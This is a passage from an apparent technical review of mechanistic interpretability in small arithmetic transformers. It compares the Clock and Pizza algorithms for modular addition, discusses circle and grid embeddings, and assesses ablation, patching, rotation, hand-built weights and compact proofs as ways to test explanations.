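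The arc is built into the model, so it isn't evidence of what training does. Zarechnev and Claude report one result suggesting that training favors a circular arc. An earlier version allowed the arc to be part of an ellipse, and training brought the ratio of its two axes to 1.005, almost a circle. But that version still required the digits to lie on a curve at regular steps. Training a free table of ten two-dimensional vectors would test whether the arc appears without being built in, and would require 17 more parameters.

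*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studied a multiplication transformer that, at 4.8 million parameters, is far from tiny. It found that the model had learned during training to store the carry into each column as an angle on a ring. The study then replaced internal vectors with vectors from matched inputs and found that the model uses this angle at its intermediate layers.

### How much each account proves

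| | Mahajne and Moldwin | Adhikari, two heads | Zarechnev and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | About 430 million windows of eight tokens | 60 sequences | 10²⁰ pairs of numbers |
| Inputs tested | Random held-out sequences | All | 10,010 pairs |
| Errors | Near zero | None | None |
| Arrangement of tokens | Learned | Learned | Arc built in |
| Change made to the trained model | None | Averaged the name vectors | None reported |

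Adhikari's accuracy result covers all 60 possible sequences. With no others to test, accuracy can't show that the model learned a rule. The model has more than 400 parameters, perhaps enough to handle some of the sequences as special cases. The evidence for a rule is the decomposition into a sum and a difference, and it would be stronger if the same pattern held for each of the 30 pairs separately.

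MicroAdder, by contrast, has 10²⁰ possible sums, too many to test. Ten thousand random tests without an error show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.03 percent, which would still allow 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong sums. Random tests also rarely contain long chains of carries. The contest includes only ten other tests to cover such extreme cases.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that this is a general problem. They prove that for any function a transformer of a certain idealised type computes, transformers with only one more attention head and six more numbers per token can match it everywhere except on one small block of inputs. Each block requires its own test, and the number of blocks can grow exponentially with input length. They also trained transformers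 to recognise correct binary additions. Some made no errors in extensive checks but still failed on a large test set, often on different inputs from one another.

Certainty would therefore have to come from the weights. MicroAdder may still make no mistakes, and a model with 57 parameters has little room for hidden exceptions. The plus-last-even model is the most promising of the three to verify from its weights, even though its measured error isn't exactly zero. Its 9,216 attention scores limit how much attention weight the head can put on anything other than the latest even number, which confines z to a small area around one of the 168 landing points. If every such area lay inside the right zone of the map, the model would be correct wherever the rule applies, including about 36 million full windows that end in a plus sign and contain an even number. Any area that didn't would show where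 to look for an error. Mahajne and Moldwin have not reported this calculation, but they have already computed the tables and map it needs.

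## Adding two numbers modulo p: one circle, several algorithms

A model that always adds one can use a single matrix to rotate every token vector by the same amount. When both numbers vary, the second number determines how far to rotate the first number's vector. Separate contributions from the two numbers can't do this, whatever token vectors the model uses.

To see why, suppose the score of answer c is u_c(a) + v_c(b), where u and v are any two tables of numbers. This describes every model in which the tokens a and b reach the logits only through fixed matrices. Average the score of the right answer over all p² pairs. For each a, the right answer takes every value from 0 to p − 1 exactly once as b varies, so the u terms contribute the average of the whole table u. The v terms likewise contribute the average of v. But the answer that is one too high also takes every value once, so its average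 score is the same, which would be impossible if the right answer always scored highest.

At least one pair must therefore give a wrong answer or a tie, so the model needs a non-linear step that combines the two numbers. In a transformer, the MLP can provide this step, and so can the attention head if its attention weights depend on the tokens.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms that start from the same circle of token vectors, E(k) = (cos wk, sin wk), where w = 2πf/p is the angle between E(k) and E(k + 1) at frequency f.

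The Clock algorithm adds the angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had described it earlier in 2023, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It uses the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

```
x = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))
y = cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb) = sin(w(a + b))
score of c = x cos(wc) + y sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))
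```

The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo p. On a clock face, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

Each product in the first two lines takes one factor from each token's vector. An attention head can compute such products because it multiplies one token's value vector by a weight that can depend on the other token.

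The Pizza algorithm adds the vectors instead:

```
E(a) + E(b) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )
```

The ten-digit adder described earlier uses the same identity, but on a short arc. A full circle brings two complications. The vector sum points at half the required angle, and the cosine in front can be negative, which reverses the direction. On a clock, 0 + 1 and 6 + 7 both give one o'clock, and their vector sums are equally long, but one points at 15 degrees and the other at 195. The vector sums of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, which runs through two opposite slices of the pizza.

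The model now has to treat both ends of the line alike and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and never differs from it by more than 0.17. Zhong and colleagues use this to get

```
|cos(wa) + cos(wb)|/2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)|/2  ≈  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))
```

The same expression on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), eight hidden units are enough to compute both. The final score for c is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b.

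The two algorithms look very different when we compare the vector after attention with the token vectors. Take p = 17 and f = 1. For 3 + 5, the Clock's vector lies exactly on the token vector of 8, while the Pizza's sum points exactly at the token vector of 4, the average of the two inputs. For 0 + 10, the Pizza's sum points midway between 13 and 14. The Pizza's vectors contain enough information to determine the answer, but the nearest token is usually not the answer.

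### Where the sum is too short

The length of the sum follows from the squared length of a sum of two unit vectors:

‖E(a) + E(b)‖² = 1 + 1 + 2 cos(w(a − b)) = 4 cos²(w(a − b)/2)

The length is therefore 2|cos(πf(a − b)/p)|. It is 2 when the numbers are equal and shrinks as they move apart on the circle. When p is even, two numbers can lie opposite each other, and their vectors then sum to zero. In the square of token vectors for p = 4, this happens for both 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, although the correct answers are 2 and 0. A model that receives only the sum must give the same answer for both, so it can get at most 14 of the 16 ordered pairs right.

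When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs nearly are. For p = 17, the shortest sums have length 0.18. Neighbouring sums of that length correspond to different answers but are only 0.07 apart, compared with 0.73 for sums of length 2, so the MLP has to draw much finer boundaries near the centre.

A second circle at another frequency can cover the weak spot. Frequency 2 doubles every angle, so numbers that were almost opposite become neighbours. The table gives the length of the sum for p = 17, with the difference counted the shorter way round:

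| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.70 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.55 | **0.18** |
| f = 2 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.48 | 0.89 | **0.18** | 0.55 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 1.97 |

For every difference, at least one of the two sums has a length of 1.2 or more. But two circles need four dimensions, so a model with d = 2 can't use this remedy.

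Wider models use several circles. Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and found six circles in its token table. When they kept only one circle, accuracy was 32.8 percent, and the errors were on pairs of numbers with particular differences. Three circles gave 91.4 percent by one count in the paper and 99.7 percent by another, and all six gave 100 percent.

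Three of the six circles were partners of the other three, at twice the frequency. Averaging two vectors on a partner circle gives the angle w(a + b) without any absolute value, but multiplied by cos(w(a − b)). This factor is negative when the numbers are nearly opposite on the main circle. The model subtracts the result, so the partner supports the right answer where the main circle is weak, but works against it when the numbers are close together. This step is linear, so it can't solve the task alone, and the three partner circles reached only 16.7 percent accuracy without the main ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the partner circles are left over from an early stage of training.

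### Circles and grids in two dimensions

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied the case where only two dimensions are available. To add two numbers modulo 17, his network sums their vectors, passes the result through 32 ReLU units and computes the answer from their outputs. He calls it a simplified transformer with constant attention. It has no normalisation, and because it has no residual connections, the ReLU layer's output replaces the sum instead of being added to it.

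There are 153 pairs when order doesn't matter. Muşat trained on 80 percent of them and tested on the rest, about 31 pairs per run. He used four settings of weight decay, with 100 random starts for each. Every row below is one setting:

| Runs with a circle | Accuracy with a circle | Accuracy without | Grid imperfections without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.2% | 102.2 |
| 1 | 77.4% | 34.8% | 72.7 |
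| 12 | 65.9% | 51.6% | 39.6 |
| 18 | 60.4% | 46.7% | 31.6 |

When the token vectors didn't form a circle, they tended to form a grid, often an imperfect one. Muşat takes each pair of tokens, finds the other pair with the nearest vector sum, and counts an imperfection if the two pairs have different answers.

In every setting where circles appeared, models with circles were more accurate on average than models with other arrangements. Within each setting, models whose grids had fewer imperfections were also more accurate, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.92. Random guessing would score about 6 percent, so most of these models had learned something, but few can have learned modular addition completely, since average accuracy never rose far above one half. His test for a circle is also loose. It requires only that the longest token vector be less than 1.2 times the shortest, and it doesn't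 check the order or spacing of the numbers.

The grids matter for anyone reading such vectors, because they solve the problem without any rotation. An invented example shows how. Place the number x + 4y at the point (x, y), so that 5 is at (1, 1), 6 at (2, 1), 13 at (1, 3) and 14 at (2, 3). The numbers 0 to 15 fill a four-by-four square, and 16 goes to (0, 4). Adding vectors adds the coordinates:

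```
5 + 14:  (1, 1) + (2, 3) = (3, 4)
6 + 13:  (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4)
```

Both pairs sum to 19, which is 2 modulo 17. Every point of the grid has one right answer, x + 4y modulo 17, and the 153 pairs share only 54 points. If the ReLU layer has learned the answer at (3, 4) from one pair, it also gets the other right. But 15 + 15 is the only pair at (6, 6), so if it is missing from the training data, no other pair supplies the answer there, and a model with a perfect grid can still get it wrong.

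Muşat explains both shapes by forces between the sums of pairs. Sums with the same answer attract each other, while sums with different answers repel each other, more strongly the closer they are, because the network has to fit a boundary between them. Together, these forces cluster the sums and produce grids. A third force acts between sums on the same side of the centre, moving those with the same answer outwards along a shared direction and pushing back those with different answers. Muşat attributes this force to weight decay, which keeps the hidden units' biases small, so their boundaries pass close to the centre. It aligns the sums on lines through the centre, as in the Pizza algorithm.

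He then removed the network and let 17 particles move under these forces alone. They formed circles, grids and imperfect grids. None of 100 simulations produced a circle with the aligning force at half strength, compared with 17 at full strength and 56 at double strength.

The simulation shows that the forces are sufficient to produce the shapes, which is weaker than Muşat's conclusion that they "fully account" for them. He chose the strength of each force and didn't compare the forces with the gradients that moved the vectors during training. That comparison would be straightforward in a model this small.

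### Adding five digits out of twelve

Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024), in *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, also set d = 2, but their task requires more of the attention head. The model receives twelve digits and must output the sum of the first five, modulo 2 or 3, ignoring the other seven. It has one attention head, an MLP with a residual connection, RMSNorm and tied embeddings.

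Because the order of the five relevant digits doesn't matter, an ideal solution would give their positions the same position vector and make the head ignore all other positions. For digits 0 and 1, the head's output could then take only six values, one for each number of ones from 0 to 5. The MLP would map counts of 0, 2 and 4 to the answer 0, and counts of 1, 3 and 5 to the answer 1. This method counts the ones and looks up the answer, without using a circle of token vectors. With digits 0, 1 and 2, the head's output could take 21 values.

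The trained models often differed from this ideal. In many, the head attended to irrelevant positions, but the value matrix mapped the vectors for 0 and 1 at those positions to almost the same point. The irrelevant digits had no effect on the result, although they appeared to in the attention table. In other models, the head attended only to relevant digits with certain values, such as nonzero digits, and the output still encoded the sum. A similar mechanism might explain the missing attention weight in the reverse-and-add-one model.

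Some models had more than six clusters because their vectors still varied with an irrelevant digit or with the order of the relevant ones. Others used what Odonnat and colleagues call "fuzzy" constructions, which worked on new sequences even though their clusters follow no obvious rule. So accuracy on new data doesn't guarantee clusters that are easy to interpret, even when d = 2 and every vector can be plotted.

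The solution a model reached depended heavily on its initial weights. The attention pattern at the end of training resembled the one at the start. Changing the batch size or learning rate with the same initial weights made little difference to the final arrangement. Odonnat and colleagues judged this by looking at individual runs and did not measure the effect.

They had better evidence that the six clusters matter. They trained models on digits 0 and 1 and then continued with 0, 1 and 2. Only models that had formed six clusters on the first task reached 100 percent on the second. Models with other solutions could score well on the first task but didn't transfer as completely.

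The plots also showed a cause of sudden jumps in the training loss. Normalisation keeps a vector's direction, and a small change to a short vector can alter its direction greatly. If a vector moves from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0), its normalised version flips to the opposite side of the circle. The same step from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0) leaves the normalised vector unchanged. A small weight update can therefore change the model's output drastically when a vector is short. In the Pizza algorithm, the vectors of two nearly opposite numbers have a short sum. Normalising this sum would remove the difference in length but magnify any small error in direction.

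### Finding the circles in 128 dimensions

In wide models, the circles are harder to see. *Progress Measures for Grokking* studied addition modulo 113. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) copies its architecture: one layer, 128 numbers per position, four attention heads, an MLP with 512 hidden units and no layer normalisation. Its five models trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs and got all the others right. The test loss dropped sharply only after about a third of the training, a delay known as grokking.

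There are 56 possible frequencies modulo 113, and 128 dimensions have room for a circle at every one, so no single plot would show them all. Researchers instead apply a Fourier transform to the token table and measure the size of each frequency's component. A few frequencies dominate, which is informative because all 56 would fit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in the weights, the attention and the internal activations, and supported their account with ablations.

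The choice of axes can create misleading shapes. By their own measure, Zhong and colleagues found circular token tables in only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy. Other tables formed lines or looping curves when plotted along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. McCracken and colleagues repeated such plots with a Fourier transform beside each one, and attribute the odd shapes to pairing axes from different frequencies. For example, plotting cos(wk) against sin(2wk) gives a figure of eight, even if the table contains a perfect circle at each frequency.

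This explains the looping curves well, but it may not explain all the tables that Zhong and colleagues classed as non-circular. Their measure allows each principal component to have its own frequency, so a low score means that frequencies are mixed within a component. Two circles of equal size could also cause this mixing, because principal component analysis does not necessarily separate them.

### The same circle in two different models

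Zhong and colleagues compared the constant-attention model described above to a standard transformer, whose attention weights depend on the tokens. Both models had clear circles in their token tables. The researchers measured how the models' outputs behaved to find out whether both used the circles in the same way.

If a model uses the Pizza algorithm, the extra factor in its score should make the logit of the right answer depend on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues test this by dividing how much the logit varies among pairs with the same difference by how much it varies among all pairs. A ratio near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, and a ratio near 1 means that it hardly matters. The ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention model and 0.85 for the standard one.

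The other test compares a logit's gradients with respect to the two token vectors, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in each. If the logit depends only on E(a) + E(b), the two gradients are equal. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the constant-attention model and 0.33 in the standard one. The high value largely follows from the constant-attention design, so the low value is more informative.

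Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention model's logits, keeping one circle at a time. Pizza explained about 99 percent of the variation and Clock about 75 percent. When they trained models that blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, the results switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider models needed a larger share to switch. At intermediate shares, a model may use some circles for one algorithm and some for the other.

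### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that these models have more in common. McCracken and colleagues compare them with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

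A circle at one frequency also narrows down the answer, though less exactly, because it gives high scores to both the right answer and the numbers close to it on that circle. The right answer has different neighbours on a circle with another frequency, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. For p = 17 and the Clock's score, frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its nearest neighbours 0.93, a gap of 0.07. Adding frequency 4 widens the gap between the right answer and the next-highest score to 0.98.

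McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. To put the right answer ahead of all others by δm with probability ρ, the number of frequencies m must satisfy

```
m > ( 2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )
```

With δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, this becomes m > ln p, which is about 4.1 for p = 59. The derivation uses several approximations, and the paper calls parts of it a heuristic. But the number of frequencies in its trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of p, for p up to several thousand.

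For p = 17, the formula suggests three frequencies, which would take up six dimensions. McCracken and colleagues say that single-frequency solutions exist but separate the answers poorly, and that networks rarely learn them in training. With d = 2, a circular solution can have only one frequency. Muşat's circles are therefore solutions that wider networks usually don't learn, and their low accuracy is less surprising.

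Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the difference between Clock and Pizza more directly. They look at what the MLP's hidden units receive before the ReLU. In the first layer, this is well approximated by

```
cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)
```

where φ and φ′ are constants for each hidden unit. If the two constants are equal in every unit, the units receive only information about E(a) + E(b), and their inputs form a disc, as in Pizza. If the constants vary independently, the inputs keep the two circles separate and form a torus, the surface of a ring.

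Across hundreds of trained networks, the constants were nearly equal whether attention was constant or ordinary. Only a network that received the two token vectors side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus. The team also examined the Clock model published by Zhong and colleagues. For the frequency shown, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation among the hidden units' inputs, and the points formed a disc. The team concludes that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

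This is strong evidence about the input to the MLP, but the earlier measurements of the output still stand, and the two could be compatible. An MLP that starts from a disc can compute scores that hardly depend on a − b, especially if it combines several frequencies. The gradient test measures what would happen if a token vector moved to where no token lies, and two networks can agree on all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 and still respond differently to such a move. If this is the explanation, the published Clock model adds vectors as Pizza does, but its attention still reacts differently to changes in the two inputs.

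The dispute is also partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compare the operations performed on a single circle, while McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy of the whole network, which they define broadly. By their own account, any hidden unit that follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem about which numbers activate it, so agreement at that level follows partly from the definition. But their findings that hidden units do follow sine waves, and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly, could have turned out otherwise.

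Neither paper tests the very small models. McCracken and colleagues' transformers always have more dimensions than tokens. Most of Muşat's runs with two dimensions for 17 tokens produced grids, which need no frequencies. A common algorithm in wide models is therefore weak evidence of which solution a two-dimensional model will find.

### What the token vectors can decide

With constant attention, the token table determines the sum for every pair, so the table alone can rule out some arrangements, such as the square for p = 4. It also shows whether the arrangement is a circle or a grid and, for a circle, its frequency.

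A circle in the table can't show how the model uses it, because a fixed shift, Clock and Pizza can all start from the same vectors. To distinguish them, a researcher has to plot the vector after attention for every pair of inputs. For a perfect circle with p = 17, the possibilities look quite different:

| Operation | Where the 153 pairs land |
|---|---|
| Clock | 17 points on one ring, one for each answer |
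| Pizza | Nine rings with 17 points each |
| The invented grid above, for comparison | 54 grid points |

In a trained model, the plot will be less regular. A change of basis turns the rings into ellipses. If the head gives more weight to one of the two numbers, a + b and b + a map to different points, and the rings split. With d = 2, the plot still contains everything the MLP receives at that position, so a researcher can colour each point by its answer and see whether the answers occupy rings, lines or grid points. With d = 128, the plot shows only one frequency at a time, and the model may treat the others differently.

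## Testing a reading by changing the model

To test whether a reading describes how a model uses its vectors, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as it would if the reading were correct. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

### Removing a part

When researchers ablate a head, an MLP or a hidden unit, they replace its output, because the next part of the model still requires an input. The replacement can be zeros, the ablated component's average output, or its output on another input, which is called resampling.

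The choice matters a great deal in two dimensions. In this invented example, a head writes the answer modulo 4 as (3, 0) plus one of the familiar vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Those four vectors also serve as the unembedding, and its learned constants cancel the (3, 0). For an input whose answer is 1:

| Head's output | Vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (3, 1) | 1, with 53% |
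| Zeros | (0, 0) | 2, with 91% |
| Average | (3, 0) | 25% for each token |
| From an input whose answer is 3 | (3, −1) | 3, with 53% |

Zeroing removes the constant (3, 0) along with the answer. This pushes the vector into a region the model never uses, where the model predicts 2 more confidently than it ever predicts a right answer. In a wide stream, such a constant can lie in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, but in a plane that the token vectors span, it always affects some of them.

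The average is safer here, but it lies at the centre of the circle, so the model never produces that vector either, and an MLP could respond to it in any way. If the circle is centred on zero, the average is zero, and RMSNorm would then magnify whatever small vector the other parts have written. Resampling always inserts a vector that the head does produce, though the combination of that vector with the rest of the stream may never occur.

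An informal online analysis examined a one-layer transformer that subtracts two-digit numbers, outputting a plus or minus sign and then the difference. The analyst zeroed the 270 of its 512 hidden units whose input clearly rises or falls with a − b. Accuracy on the sign fell from 98.5 to 12.7 percent. Always answering "plus" would have scored 50.5 percent, so zeroing these units must have pushed the model towards wrong tokens. As a control, zeroing the other 242 units changed almost nothing.

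In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of replacement can change which parts of a model seem to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an extreme example from language models, where zeroing and resampling the same neurons gave completely conflicting results.

If accuracy falls under all three replacements, the model very probably needs the part. But the fall doesn't show what the part computes, as with the MLP of the reverse-and-add-one model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the intact model may still use the part, because later parts sometimes compensate for a missing one.

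### Swapping one token for another

Patching also replaces a vector, but it predicts the exact new answer. For a model that adds s modulo p, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on an input that contains the token j and save the vector said to carry it.
2. Run the model on the same input with k in place of j.
3. During this second run, overwrite the vector said to carry k with the saved one.
4. Check whether the output changes from k + s to j + s.

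Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to swap vectors between runs. Putting a vector from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the model needs the original vector. Putting the original vector into the altered run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the right answer.

If the output becomes j + s for every pair of tokens, the patched vector carries the information that determines the answer. But some patches would succeed whatever algorithm the model uses. In a one-layer model, the prediction depends only on the residual vector at the last position after the head has written to it, so copying that whole vector from the other run also copies that run's answer. The test is informative when the patch replaces only one component of that vector, such as the head's output.

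Patching also can't show where the addition happens. The output is j + s whether the head copies j and the MLP adds s, or the head adds s itself and the saved vector already contains j + s. One way to distinguish these cases is to replace the saved vector with the vector for j from the token table. If the model still outputs j + s, the later parts of the model add s, but if it outputs j, they only read out the token. This works best when the embeddings are tied and the head writes vectors on the same scale as the table, since otherwise the later parts may not be able to use the inserted vector.

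### Rotating the vector

If the tokens lie on a circle with centre m, and R is the rotation that takes each token to the next, one can replace the residual vector h with

h′ = m + R(h − m).

The output should then move up by one for every input. Patching needs a saved vector for each token, while this test applies one rule to all of them. It can also test points where no token lies. After half a step, for example, a linear readout from a regular circle should give two neighbouring answers the same score.

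Nikolay Yudin tried such rotations in *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*, an unreviewed, single-author note. His transformer divides numbers modulo 97 and is far from tiny, with two layers and d = 384. Division becomes subtraction if we write each number as a power of a fixed number g and work with the exponents, called discrete logarithms. Modulo 5 with g = 2, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 have the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. Dividing 3 by 4 means subtracting their exponents, 3 − 2 = 1, and 1 is the exponent of 2, so the answer is 2. We can check this by multiplying 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5.

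Modulo 97, the exponents lie on a circle with 96 places. Yudin rotated the model's final vector by between 1 and 48 places in either direction, and the output moved by the right amount in 96.7 percent of cases. He changed the vector just before the unembedding, so the result shows that the unembedding reads answers from circles, but it gives little evidence about how the earlier layers do the division.

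In a second test, Yudin replaced the final vector with the average of all final vectors that produce a chosen answer. The model gave that answer every time. This had to happen, with or without circles, assuming the unembedding has no learned constants. If each vector in an average scores answer t above answer c, the average does too, because the difference between two scores is linear in the vector. RMSNorm doesn't change which score is larger.

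The third test took the difference between two answers' vectors, scaled it to the desired number of steps and added it to the final vector. It worked only about half the time, and the results got much worse beyond four or five steps. The model receives only the endpoint of this straight line, which counts against Yudin's explanation that the line cuts through a region where the model never produced vectors. On a clock face, the difference between the vectors of 0 and 1 is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding it six times to the vector for 0, (1, 0), gives (0.20, 3.0), which points almost exactly at 3 instead of 6.

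In his next note, *Four algorithms in one tiny brain*, Yudin (2026) added the difference between the actual vectors of the old and new answers. This change also follows a straight line, but it ends in the right place, and it worked 97 to 100 percent of the time. Random changes of the same length succeeded no more often than chance.

### Replacing a part with a formula

A reading can also be precise enough to replace a component. Researchers write down a formula for the component's output, overwrite the real output with the formula's values and measure the loss. The subtraction model's analyst did this step by step on all 10,000 problems:

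| What the analyst replaced | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Attention weights: one head reads only the larger number, another only the smaller | 0.0168 | not reported |
| The heads' contributions to the hidden units: straight lines plus waves | 0.0341 | 99.68% |
| The hidden units' inputs: a simpler formula in a and b | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| The hidden units' outputs: another formula | 2.496 | 19.79% |
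| The same, with one term multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% |

Replacing the heads' contributions with fitted functions nearly doubled the loss, but the number of wrong answers rose only from about 6 to about 32. Simplifying the attention weights slightly lowered the loss, so the model doesn't need whatever the simplification left out.

The formula for the hidden units' outputs failed badly. Multiplying one term by 2π fixed most of the problem, but the analyst had no derivation for this factor. A correction chosen because it lowers the loss is weaker evidence than a formula fixed in advance. The analyst was about 85 percent confident of having found the algorithm.

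The fraction of variation that a formula explains is a poor substitute for this test, because the next part of the model can depend on the few percent left unexplained. The fits to the heads' contributions explained about 97 percent or more of the variation in most units, yet dropping a small term for slight spreading around the main frequencies raised the loss more than tenfold.

A successful replacement shows that the formula preserves what the rest of the model uses on the inputs tested. However, the remaining trained components may correct the formula's errors. A useful baseline is the loss after replacing the same component with its average output. If the loss with the formula is close to this baseline, the formula has explained little.

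### Building the weights by hand

In the most complete version of this test, researchers replace all the model's weights with ones computed from their explanation, without any training, and run the model. Yudin did this for division modulo 97. The token vectors place each number on a circle according to its exponent, attention brings the two vectors together, the MLP multiplies their coordinates, and the unembedding reads off the difference of the angles. The hand-built model got all 9,216 divisions right.

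This shows that the recipe has no missing steps and that the architecture can carry it out. Yudin also argues that the script would have failed if he had been wrong about which components of the trained model share the circles, but this doesn't follow, because the script never uses the trained weights. His own observations also show that the two models reach the same answers differently. In the trained model, the token embedding stays close to random and the circle appears only after attention has acted, while in the hand-built model the circle is already in the token embedding.

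*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in a transformer trained on modular multiplication, which makes the general idea more plausible. A direct test for Yudin's model would be to align the two models' residual vectors at a point midway through and let the second half of each model finish the other's computation. If accuracy stayed high in both directions, the aligned vectors would have the same meaning in both models at that point.

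### Can one explanation be singled out?

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such competing explanations in networks small enough to list them all. They used plain feed-forward networks, not transformers. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

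There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One way is to compute "a or b" and "a and b", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then check that either is true. These algorithms have different intermediate results, so it seems reasonable to expect a given network to contain one or the other.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. First they listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. For each of these, they counted the ways to label its units as logic gates consistently with their activations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

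For the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could hold the intermediate results. They tested these units with a form of patching. If one changes an intermediate result in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the network, both must give the same output. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

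As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

Some of this abundance comes from lenient criteria. Adding an idle unit to a circuit is enough for it to count as a second circuit. The labels only have to split each unit's activations into zeros and ones, so an explanation doesn't have to predict how large the activations are, which the formulas for the subtraction model did. But the second search used interventions and still didn't determine which algorithm was right. So more than one account of the intermediate steps can pass a patching test.

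Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a model. If the aim is to know what the model actually does, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the choice to one.

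Later work has studied the problem in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs, and exchanging internal vectors between frequency groups didn't change the result. The researchers concluded that the circuits share one mechanism. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method found different computations. This makes the finding of Méloux and colleagues about circuits less worrying, because circuits with different connections can run the same algorithm. It doesn't address their finding that one circuit can have several interpretations.

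*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique and measures the practical consequences when someone submits one as evidence.

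### Every input and many seeds

In the reverse-and-add-one model, one can run the patching test on every input by pairing each of the 65,536 inputs with the three others that differ only in a chosen digit. That makes 196,608 patches per digit, which an ordinary computer can handle. This gives an exact count of failures instead of an estimate, and each failure is a specific case to investigate.

This doesn't make the explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues had only four basic inputs to check. Rival explanations can still differ on vectors that no input produces. Rotation by half a step is one way to test such vectors, though we have no reason to expect a model to behave sensibly there.

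Training with many random seeds tests whether the explanation describes the task and architecture or just one run. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained 151 transformers on addition modulo 59. Their explanation requires each hidden unit to read and write the same frequency. This held for every unit they considered in 100 of the models, and for all but a few in another 27. The other 24 had more exceptions, which someone studying a single run could easily have missed.

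### Compact proofs

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to derive a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy from the weights. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A compact proof must reach its bound with much less computation, which is only possible by using the model's structure.

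Their transformers have one attention head, no MLP and d = 32. They read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The explanation is that the head attends to larger numbers more strongly and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight before scaling by about 3.4.

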